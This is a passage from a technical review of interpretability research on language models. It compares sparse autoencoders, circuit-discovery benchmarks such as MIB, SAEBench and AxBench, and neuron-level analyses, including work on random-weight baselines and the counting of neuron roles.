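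When all features were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9 percent of them. BatchTopK closely matched only 3 of the 3,200, yet it explained about 67 percent of the variance. The researchers then made some features much more common than others, as in real models. TopK recovered 43 percent, and the other three designs recovered 7 to 9 percent while explaining about 71 percent of the variance.

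Part of this gap arises because some features are much more active than others. Under the distribution they used, the most common 8 percent of features account for over half of all feature activity, so an SAE can explain much of the variance without finding the rest. For the same reason, the low recovery rates understate how much of the activity the SAEs captured. The data also had few dimensions for the number of features. According to the estimate $k\log(n/k)$ from the theory of superposition, identifying 20 active features among 3,200 takes on the order of 100 dimensions, which is all the data had. Still, TopK succeeded when the features were equally common, which proves that recovery was possible in that case, and explained variance did not reveal that the other designs had failed.

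Board games are a middle case between artificial data and language. A transformer trained on game records has learned something real, and the rules determine the exact position after every move. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, cite a 2024 study of chess by Karvonen and colleagues, which found that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from ones with random weights. Heap and colleagues doubt that this result carries over to language, where most concepts are rare. Rare concepts suit a method that looks for sparse features, but a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

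### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap and colleagues made the same comparison for language, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the original models and on versions with random weights. A language model then described 100 units sampled from each SAE and used each description to judge whether the unit fires on highlighted tokens.

In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights largely overlapped. A control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared scored near chance, so the test was not simply too easy. In the smallest models, the SAEs for trained weights scored higher, which fits the clear difference Bricken and colleagues found in their one-layer model. Explained variance and the similarity between activations and their reconstructions also often failed to separate trained from random models.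 Loss recovered can't serve as a test here, because a random model predicts text badly with or without an SAE.

It may seem odd that a random network has interpretable features at all. One explanation is that text already has a sparse structure and random weights preserve it. If the input is a sparse sum of directions, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z,$$

which is a sum of new directions with the same strengths. An SAE could therefore find a unit for the word "bank" in a network that has learned nothing about banks. Random networks may also make activations sparser than their inputs, and Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

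The two kinds of network did differ on one measure, the number of different tokens a unit responds to. Units in later layers of trained models responded to more varied tokens, while those in random models still responded to only one or a few. SAEs therefore do find something in trained models that is missing from random ones, but the usual scores largely do not capture it.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE instead. In their mildest version, each unit's direction could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. On Gemma-2-2B, this SAE scored 0.88 for interpretability, and a fully trained one scored 0.90. It scored 0.73, and the fully trained one 0.72, on a causal editing test, which measures whether swapping units can change one fact about a place, such as the country Paris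 is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

This baseline is less random than it sounds. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 in any direction perpendicular to it. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.02, so the SAE could still learn a lot. When the researchers completely froze either the directions or the encoder, explained variance fell from 0.85 to about 0.6, and the causal editing score also fell to about 0.6. Both scores therefore reflect some of what an SAE learns.

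Sparse probing failed more clearly. It measures how well the single best unit detects a concept, such as positive sentiment. An SAE with frozen random directions reached 0.70 accuracy, the same as a fully trained one, and an SAE with a frozen encoder reached 0.65, compared with 0.50 for guessing. With over 70,000 units to choose from, a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

### Many explanations can pass

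A method can also go wrong because the criteria for a good explanation accept too many explanations. The usual formal criterion is causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some map links the network's activations to the algorithm's variables so that interventions on one have the same effect as matching interventions on the other. In the example with S and T, the map specifies which activations stand for each variable, and every swap must produce the output that the algorithm predicts, such as 70. The share of swaps that do so is called interchange intervention accuracy.

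In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that pass such criteria in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be computed as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a".

The researchers first looked for circuits that still gave every correct answer after they deleted the rest of the network, and found 85. They then assigned logical operations to each circuit's neurons in every way consistent with the neurons' activations, which gave an average of 536 interpretations per circuit. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for groups of neurons that behaved like the algorithms' variables. Both algorithms reached perfect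 interchange accuracy, with a total of 159 mappings across the two.

So many circuits passed partly because the test was lenient, requiring only that a circuit produce the right outputs. Wang and colleagues' completeness test would probably reject many of them. But the 159 mappings also passed the stricter causal test.

The problem grew with the size of the network. Increasing each hidden layer from two neurons to five raised the median number of interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, up to about four operations. This gives some hope for language models, which must use their capacity for many tasks. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

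Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved more generally that if the map can be any reversible function, any network can be perfectly aligned with any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. Roughly, different inputs must produce different activations, and the later layers must be able to produce every output. The map can then carry out the algorithm itself. It can identify the input from the activation, calculate S and T, and, after someone swaps S, convert the result into an activation that makes the network output 70.

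In experiments, their maps reached 100 percent interchange accuracy on the indirect-object task in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. A perfect score therefore means little unless we know how powerful the map was.

### Narrowing the explanations down

Most studies avoid this problem by allowing only linear maps, to which the theorem does not apply. This restriction assumes that networks store the relevant variables linearly, and researchers have found exceptions. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow beyond linear maps. Linear maps can also mislead researchers about where a computation takes place. Suppose a layer in the S and T example holds only copies of the four inputs. The sum a + b is a linear function of these activations, so swapping it gives 70 even if the network does not add the numbers until a later layer.

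Testing an alignment on inputs not used to fit it would expose a map that had memorised its answers, but not one that carries out the algorithm itself, since that map works on new inputs too. The complexity of the map may be more informative. Sutter and colleagues found that as training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect alignment on the indirect-object task. Reporting the simplest map that works for a trained network next to the simplest one for a random network would at least show how much the training contributed.

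Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's activations and to justify whatever it leaves out. In their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation was not enough to single one out. They also consider accepting several explanations at once. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which rest on different quantities but give the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a behaviour may likewise not need a unique explanation, as long as the explanations agree about whatever that person plans to do. The Clock and Pizza algorithms give the same sums, but anyone who wants to edit the network's neurons has to know which one it uses.

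### How planted mechanisms differ from learned ones

Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case test because a method that fails on such small models is unlikely to succeed on large ones. Success on the small models, however, does not show that a method will work on large ones. Each InterpBench model performs a single task and so has too few features to show superposition, which is why they did not use the benchmark to test SAEs. Their training method also prevents parts outside the circuit from affecting the output, which largely rules out backup heads like those in GPT-2. The artificial data that Korznikov and colleagues used for SAEs has a similar limitation, because its features occur independently.

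Results from Geng and colleagues suggest that these differences matter. When activations were replaced with those from other prompts, faithfulness misranked 8.7 percent of all pairs of discovered circuits on the planted mechanisms and 18.0 percent on the pretrained language models. However, the two groups also differed in their tasks and in the circuits compared.

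## Comparisons of methods on shared tasks

Researchers compare interpretability methods on pretrained language models by giving them the same task and measuring which does it best, because nobody has built a known mechanism into these models to check the methods against.

### MIB: finding circuits

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with one track for methods that locate circuits and another for methods that locate a single variable in a model's activations. Both tracks use indirect-object sentences, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and grade-school science questions from the ARC dataset. The pretrained models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Every prompt comes with fixed corrupted counterparts that supply the replacement activations, because the choice of counterpart partly defines the task.

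A circuit's faithfulness depends on its size, so each method has to produce circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the model's edges to all of them. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share $k$ of the edges, the two scores are

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

Suppose faithfulness is 0.5 for circuits with up to 10 percent of the edges, 1.2 between 10 and 50 percent, and 1 above that. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is 0.05 + 0.48 + 0.5 = 1.03, and the circuit-model distance (CMD) is 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.13. Circuits in the middle range favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does, which improves CPR but worsens CMD, for which 0 is ideal.

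EAP-IG did best on average on both scores. On the indirect-object task, its CMD was at most 0.04 in all four models, compared with about 0.7 for edges ranked at random. It did worse on the harder science questions, where its CMD in Llama was 0.22. EAP-IG approximates the effect of patching each edge. Exact patching gave a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen on the indirect-object task. Mueller and colleagues suspect that exact patching did poorly in Qwen because it was too slow to run on enough examples. They also point out that the effects of single edges may not predict the effect of ablating many together.

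These low distances are weak evidence about small circuits, because both scores give every percentage point of circuit size the same weight. A method whose circuits were useless below 1 percent of the edges and perfect above it would still have a CMD of about 0.01. In GPT-2 small, 1 percent is about 320 edges, while the ACDC circuit for comparing years had 68 edges.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on an open competition that used the benchmark, in which no method led on both CPR and CMD. One team averaged the scores from three variants of EAP and a slower pruning method, which raised CPR on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small from 1.85 to 2.43. A value so far above 1 means the circuits favour the right name much more strongly than the model does, so it is weak evidence that they explain the model. Another team resampled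 the training prompts and discarded edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples. Its CMD matched or slightly beat EAP-IG's on the indirect-object task but was worse on the colour questions in Llama, at 0.45 against 0.14.

### MIB: finding a variable

The other track uses interchange interventions to test whether part of an activation plays the role of a variable in a proposed algorithm. For example, adding 17 and 25 column by column requires carrying a 1, but adding 30 and 47 does not. If a researcher runs the model on 17 + 25 and overwrites the part of the activation that supposedly holds the carried digit with its value from 30 + 47, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

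The methods differ in how they divide the activation into parts. Some use single coordinates, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) or the units of publicly released SAEs, and an algorithm learns from labelled examples which of these parts to swap. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead uses the labelled examples to train new directions to swap. The table shows the percentage of swaps that produced the predicted answer in Llama, averaged over layers. The first two columns concern the position of the right answer among the options.

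| Parts swapped | Position, colour questions | Position, easy science questions | Country of a city | Carried digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained by DAS | 77 | 74 | 58 | 54 |
| Single coordinates | 66 | 69 | 53 | 47 |
| SAE units | 58 | 55 | 50 | 38 |
| Principal components | 53 | 72 | 48 | 37 |
| The whole vector | 46 | 47 | 47 | 35 |

DAS had an obvious advantage because it was the only method that could shape its parts to fit the variable. The result for SAEs is more surprising. Mueller and colleagues write that SAE features are no better than neurons, which means that the SAEs failed at their purpose of making these variables easier to isolate. But by "neurons" they mean the coordinates of any hidden vector, here mostly of the residual stream. These coordinates can do well in this test even if they mean nothing individually, because the algorithm may swap hundreds of them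 together. Their performance therefore does not show that individual coordinates are interpretable.

Every method was at chance on the carried digit in Gemma, and Mueller and colleagues allow that the models may not have such a variable. This is quite plausible, since the attribution graphs of addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku did not match the method taught in school. The result shows a limit of the whole track, because a low score can come from a bad method or from a bad hypothesis about the model.

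A high score can also mislead. In the competition, one team trained DAS with extra nonlinear functions and raised the score for countries in Llama from 58 to 70 percent. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods may find variables the model doesn't have, and they ask for further controls. Sutter and colleagues had already proved that this can happen with sufficiently powerful maps.

### SAEBench and its audit

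Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs, in seven designs, on Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M, and compared them in *SAEBench* on eight measures. These include reconstruction, automated descriptions, absorption, how well a single unit detects a concept, and the causal editing of facts about places (a test called RAVEL). In an unlearning test, they suppressed units to see whether this removed a model's knowledge of hazardous biology without harming its knowledge of other subjects.

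The last two measures adapt the method Marks and colleagues used to repair a classifier. Spurious correlation removal measures how much of a classifier's gender bias disappears when researchers ablate a few units. Targeted probe perturbation uses one classifier per profession and tests whether ablating the units most relevant to one classifier damages it without damaging the others.

SAEs that reconstructed activations better did not reliably do better on other measures. Among SAEs with fewer than 100 active units, BatchTopK had the best reconstruction and Matryoshka ranked fifth of seven. But in the usual range of 40 to 200 active units, Matryoshka SAEs scored best on absorption, RAVEL, concept detection and both ablation measures. Larger dictionaries generally improved reconstruction and descriptions but worsened absorption in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka. On Pythia-160M,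 Matryoshka lost its advantage in removing spurious correlations, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to the small model representing the concepts less well.

The value of these rankings depends on the measures used. Chanin (2026), who helped build the benchmark, audited six of its measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation failed the audit. With 500 units ablated, both scores fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Chanin also built a perfect SAE for artificial data with 16,384 known features, using their true directions. Even with only 10 units ablated, spurious correlation removal ranked this SAE below 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

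So two of the five measures on which Matryoshka SAEs led provide little evidence that they are better. The lead on RAVEL is more reliable, since RAVEL's overall score barely changed between repeated runs on the same SAE. The audit did not cover absorption.

Small design changes are even harder to judge. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design from three random starting points each and scored them on 34 measures. The differences between variants clearly exceeded the noise on only seven measures, four of which measured reconstruction. On nine others, a different variant scored best from each starting point, so training each variant once and reporting the best would mostly reflect chance on those measures.

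### AxBench: SAEs against prompting

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs with ordinary ways of detecting a concept in text and of getting a model to write about it. It uses 500 concepts for each of two layers in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A language model wrote texts that contain each concept, and harder test texts that use a related word in another sense.

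The score for detection is the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher value than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, the researchers add a multiple of a direction to the model's activations while it answers an unrelated instruction:

$$h' = h + \alpha w.$$

Another language model then rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it contains the concept, whether it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, or zero if any of them is zero. For example, an answer rated 2, 1 and 2 scores 3 / (½ + 1 + ½) = 1.5.

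| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE unit chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE unit chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

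Difference of means is a very simple method. It averages the activations over texts with the concept and subtracts the average over texts without it. It beat SAEs on both tasks with only 144 training examples per concept, even though Wu and colleagues took the concepts from the published labels of the SAEs' units, which should have favoured the SAEs.

The difference between the two SAE rows suggests a cause. When the researchers chose the unit using the labelled examples instead of its label, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionaries therefore often had a suitable unit, but selection by label picked the wrong one. Even so, 0.917 is barely above the score of a classifier that counts words, so the detection task does not require much understanding. Choosing units this way did not improve steering. Good detection also did not guarantee good steering, since linear probes were near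 the top in detection but below the SAEs in steering.

### SAEs against linear probes

A linear probe uses the whole activation, while an SAE probe uses only the few SAE units whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples. There was reason to expect this restriction to help when labels are scarce or wrong, or when the test data differ from the training data, because a classifier with only a few meaningful units has fewer ways to fit accidental patterns in the training data.

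In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes with scarce data, noisy labels and shifted test data. According to Chanin's summary, the probes did worse than plain logistic regression under these conditions. In their own post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team says more mildly that SAE probes did not consistently beat the baselines in difficult conditions. SAEs at first looked promising for finding spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets, but the team then got similar results with simple methods without SAEs.

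*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, a March 2025 post by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, compares probes trained to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. The team tested the probes on new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Linear probes on the full activation were nearly perfect, and probes on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features did worse. The team concluded that linear probes work very well and take little compute, and it gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority some time before its broader change of strategy.

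One likely reason is that a linear probe can use information that the SAE fails to reconstruct, while an SAE probe cannot. The task was also close to ideal for linear probes, since the concept was known in advance, there were labels to train on and the baseline left almost no room for improvement. These conditions are realistic for someone building a monitor, though, and the SAE had been expected to help with the shift to new jailbreaks in particular.

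### Do the negative results hold up?

Defenders of SAEs reply that these tests applied them to the wrong tasks. *Position* (2025), which argues for using SAEs as discovery tools, separates tasks that begin with a known concept from tasks that aim to find one. Someone who wants to detect harmful intent already has the concept and can train a probe for it. Someone auditing a model for bias, or searching patient records for predictors of an illness, may not know what to train a probe for.

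A linear probe cannot replace an SAE where there are no labels, but SAEs may not be the best tool there. Simple baselines matched them on two discovery tasks, finding spurious correlations and finding bad datasets. The 2026 studies by Chanin and by Jørgensen and Hansen don't settle whether SAEs are the best tool for discovery, because both score SAEs against existing labels.

Another complaint is that the SAEs in these tests, or their labels, were weak. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled units in Gemma Scope, the family of SAEs that Wu and colleagues had used. They ran posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums through Gemma-2-9B, looked for units that fire on posts with a particular tag, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches. Units found using some of the forums steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but SAEs were still not fully competitive with prompting.

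This supports the diagnosis that bad labels caused much of the problem, but it does not repeat the original comparison. Wu and colleagues chose the concepts first and then looked for a matching unit, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only concepts for which they had found a good unit. Jørgensen and Hansen's LoRA figure comes from the old set of concepts, and the new ones were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. A dictionary that steers well towards these 50 concepts may not help someone who needs a different one. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a form of controlled damage and see its value in checking what a unit means.

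A mismatch between the SAEs and the models is unlikely to explain the gap in AxBench. For the 2B model, Wu and colleagues used SAEs trained on the base model and tested them on the instruction-tuned one, because no others were available. Yet SAEs steered the 2B model no worse than the 9B model, and detected concepts in it somewhat better.

SAEBench gives limited but real support to Matryoshka SAEs, a newer design, and Chanin's audit shows that a smaller improvement could easily be noise. But both studies compare SAEs mainly with other SAEs. A design that outperforms other SAEs can still do worse than a linear probe, and neither study reports a newer design outperforming one. In their post, Kantamneni and colleagues also doubt that progress in reconstruction is a good guide to progress on such tasks.

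### Useful methods and true explanations

Nearly all of these scores measure how well a method does a task, such as preserving a behaviour with few edges, detecting a concept or steering text. A method can score well without correctly explaining how the model works. Prompting, which does not explain the model's workings, had the best steering results in AxBench. The circuit scores come closer to testing explanations, but, as Sheng and Fu argue, many different circuits can preserve the same behaviour.

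Only one model in MIB has a known circuit, a small model with a circuit planted for the indirect-object task. There, methods can be scored by how often they rank a true edge above a false one. EAP-IG, the overall winner, scored 71 percent. A method that follows similarities between activations without any intervention scored the same, although its circuits were far less faithful in the pretrained models, with a CMD of 0.42 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small against 0.03 for EAP-IG. Patching every edge exactly scored only 28 percent, worse than chance. One model and one task are limited evidence, and exact patching may again have suffered from too few examples. Still, in this model, ranking the methods by faithfulness and ranking them by how well they identified true edges gave clearly different orders.

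No task in MIB, SAEBench or AxBench compares the two research traditions by scoring a full circuit of learned features, such as an attribution graph, against a circuit of heads or neurons for the same behaviour. MIB's circuit track covers heads, MLP blocks and individual coordinates, while SAE units appear only in its other track, which looks for one variable at a time. SAEBench and AxBench test units singly or in small sets. Barez and colleagues have proposed a common framework for evaluating claims from both traditions.

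## Neurons and weights as alternatives to learned features

Learned features come from a second network, so that network's errors carry over into any explanation that uses them. Researchers accepted these errors because neurons seemed unreadable. Several groups have since tested whether neurons are unreadable. Others have used pieces of the weights as their unit of analysis, or have trained models whose weights are easier to follow.

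### Circuits made of MLP neurons

Marks and colleagues compared learned features with neurons on subject–verb agreement, and the neurons did much worse. Arora and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Llama 3.1 8B and found that much of the gap arose because earlier studies had treated the entries of the MLP block's output, the vector that $W_2$ produces, as neurons. As with the coordinates of the residual stream, there is little reason to expect any single entry to be meaningful. When Arora and colleagues instead used the activations just before $W_2$, which are neurons in the usual sense, their circuits were about 100 times smaller.

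They picked the units with the largest estimated effects on 300 pairs of prompts and tested them on 40 other pairs. To measure faithfulness, they set all other units to their averages. They also ablated only the chosen units, which should remove as much of the logit difference as possible.

The rest of the gap came from how they estimated effects. Integrated gradients, the averaging method behind EAP-IG, took ten backward passes and is noisy in deep models. The team replaced it with RelP, which needs one backward pass through a simplified copy of the model. As in an attribution graph, the copy's attention weights and normalisation divisors stay frozen at the values they had on the prompt. The neurons need a further simplification. In Llama and many other recent models, a neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, a gate $g$ and a second value $u$, and multiplies them:

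$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u, \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(g) = g\,s(g),$$

where $s$ is a smooth switch that rises from 0 to 1. Suppose $g$ is 2 and $u$ is 3. The switch is then at 0.88 and the activation is 5.3. With the switch frozen, multiplying each input by its gradient credits 5.3 to $g$ and another 5.3 to $u$, which is twice what the neuron produced. RelP halves both, so that the credit adds up correctly from layer to layer.

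With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, though the model has roughly 459,000 at each token position. The SAEs no longer had an advantage, even though their circuits could include error nodes. The findings also held when the method used zero as its baseline instead of a second prompt, which matters because most real text has no natural counterpart to compare it with.

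Subject–verb agreement is an easy case, and neurons outside the circuit keep their average values, so the circuit only has to supply the difference between singular and plural. The circuits also contain only MLP neurons, so they don't show how attention heads carry the subject's grammatical number to the verb.

Arora and colleagues also studied the Dallas and Austin example in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. They found small sets of neurons for single steps, such as going from a city to its state, and steering these neurons changed the model's answer. Anthropic's researchers had needed a transcoder with millions of units to find such steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The match makes it less likely that the intermediate step is a product of transcoder training, but it doesn't confirm Anthropic's graph because the two models differ.

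### The car circuit and a retrained InceptionV1

A small circuit can still consist of neurons that nobody understands. Cammarata claims more broadly that most neurons are understandable and that researchers misread the evidence against this.

Part of that evidence was the original example of superposition, in which Chris Olah and colleagues thought a network stored a car signal in several dog neurons for later neurons to read. Cammarata, who found the circuit with Olah in 2019, now writes that no later neuron reads that combination. He never saw another such circuit and knows of no other in print. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, he now thinks the neuron that fires for cats and cars responds to a V shape they share. This is plausible for cat faces and the fronts of cars, but it is less obvious why a V detector would also fire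 for cat legs.

Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, keeping its size and training data but adding architectural changes that help deep layers learn. He finds 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the retrained network's last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and the two theories predict different effects of size. In the toy models of superposition, unrelated features share dimensions when the network has too few to give each feature its own. In his smaller image models, neurons represented broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger models had several neurons for specific cars.

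This is probably his best evidence, but it comes from a favourable case. InceptionV1 sorts photographs into about 1,000 classes, and its last layer has 1,024 channels, so that layer has little need for many more features than neurons. A language model has to handle far more concepts. The person who judged the neurons easy to interpret also proposed the theory.

The result also doesn't settle what happens in the original network. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes polysemantic neurons as a major barrier to the early circuits work and applies SAEs to the network's early layers to overcome it. Cammarata retrained the original design unchanged, which still produced messy deep layers. He then followed the least legible neurons he could find, and reports that they took on meanings close to their existing ones rather than arbitrary ones.

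He calls this pattern recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well call it polysemantic. But a chain of associations can connect almost any two concepts after the fact, so the explanation is much stronger when someone has watched the intermediate steps appear during training.

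### What counts as one job

In the essay, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. The neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream when the activation is positive and subtracts it when the activation is negative. In the formula above, SiLU never falls far below zero, so a strong activation has the same sign as $u$.

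Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately makes a high score easier to achieve. A neuron that fires positively for chemistry and negatively for cricket would count as two clean poles, although it is polysemantic by the older definition.

The percentage also depends on how weak an activation one counts and on what one treats as a single thing, as Cammarata says in a footnote. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also fires weakly for other voyages and for steam engines of the period. His tool had also attributed some unrelated functions to this neuron, but inspection showed that the neuron was often firing where "boat" came next. The tool had missed this because it looked only at the preceding text. He considers the percentage a rough indication.

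The model, the tool and the criterion all changed between the 2023 figure of under 2 percent for GPT-2's neurons and the later figure of 90 percent, so the rise does not measure progress on a single scale. At about the time of the GPT-2 result, Bricken and colleagues scored the neurons of their one-layer model on a scale up to 14, and the median score was 0.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that Cammarata uses the word "readable" too loosely. In *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Nanda calls the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. Chris Potts doubts that the essay makes the underlying problems any easier, and Jacob Hilton thinks it gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. These objections could hold even if the 90 percent figure is right, because one could know the main function of every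 neuron and still have little idea how thousands of them combine to produce an answer. Cammarata acknowledges that it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter.

### How many neurons a model needs per token

The technical companion to the essay studies a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Tigges and colleagues set out three ways neurons could be bad units of analysis. Neurons might have no identifiable roles of their own, they might fire strongly for things that no short description covers, or their descriptions might be too vague to predict anything.

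The team first checked how much of the neurons' activity matters. On each token they removed the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the chosen experts, leaving 320 of 4,096 per layer. The loss rose by 2.9 percent, which they call a modest effect. The rise is small in absolute terms, but if the loss was 2.0 and each tenfold increase in training compute lowers it by 0.2, as in the earlier example about SAEs, it is equivalent to losing about half the compute.

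A follow-up shows how much the result depends on the model and on whether one counts the share or the number of neurons needed. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9 percent rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, had to keep. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning that every token passes through all of the model's MLP neurons. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still had to keep about 20 times as many.

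| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The fixed percentage is a somewhat stricter test for larger models because their loss is lower. A rise of 2.9 percent is 0.087 for a model with a loss of 3.0 and 0.058 for one with a loss of 2.0. This may explain part of the 20-fold increase, but hardly all of it.

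Someone would have to read 286,000 neurons to account for everything the model does on one token. That is too many for anyone to read, but it does not show that any particular neuron is hard to read. The 200 neurons that control subject–verb agreement account for a much narrower behaviour.

inneratom-ai also recounted the figure for Goodfire's model. The 7.8 percent of neurons that Tigges and colleagues kept leaves out an expert that processes every token, which they had not pruned at all. Once this expert is included, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together brings the necessary share down to 12 percent.

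Mixture-of-experts models may also make neurons look more selective than they are. The strongest activations of an expert's neurons fall on few distinct tokens, but the expert receives only the tokens that the router sends it. When inneratom-ai grouped the tokens in two such models with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their selectivity came from sorting the tokens. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B may be different, because its router's choices depend much less on which token it receives.

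### Modes and tests of descriptions

Tigges and colleagues counted a neuron's roles by tracing which earlier neurons drove its firings and which later neurons used its output, then clustering these small circuits into groups called modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode with nearly all of the causal importance. One neuron, for example, mainly deals with Colorado but has a rare mode for "tornado". The team agrees that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

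This is a better criterion than whether two texts seem related to a human reader, because two firings can look unrelated and still serve the same function in the network. But the number of modes still depends on how finely the algorithm clusters.

A low mode count would also mean little if arbitrary directions in the same activations had equally few modes. This is plausible, because Korznikov and colleagues found that an SAE with frozen random directions could match a trained one at detecting concepts. The companion paper includes random-direction baselines, but its headline figures cover only neurons, so those figures alone can't show that neurons are better than arbitrary directions.

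Next, the team had agents run experiments on individual neurons and write descriptions of them. They tested the descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection.** A language model used the description to predict whether the neuron fires in a passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** A model used the description to predict the neuron's activation on every token, in the range where the neuron fires strongly. The researchers ablated the neuron, put the predicted activations in its place and measured how much of the damage this repaired. It repaired 73 percent of what they estimate could be repaired.
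- **Synthesis.** A model used the description to write new text, which made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

A vague description could pass the first test. "Places in the American West", for example, would easily separate the passages on which the Colorado neuron fires from random ones. A description that is too narrow could pass the third test, because a neuron with two roles will fire strongly on text that matches a description of only one. Simulation can penalise both errors, though it covers only strong firings. Tigges and colleagues found most of the neurons' influence in these firings, above the 97th percentile of activations and below the 3rd.

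A further objection concerns the texts the researchers used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that a main purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour nobody has seen yet. A theory of neurons should therefore also hold on unusual inputs, where a description that is accurate on ordinary text can fail. These inputs include gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, strange tokens that make models malfunction, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself.

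### What a neuron writes

Most descriptions of neurons are based on the inputs that make them fire. But whatever the input, a neuron that fires adds a multiple of the same fixed vector, a column of $W_2$, to the residual stream. Two inputs that seem unrelated may need the same addition.

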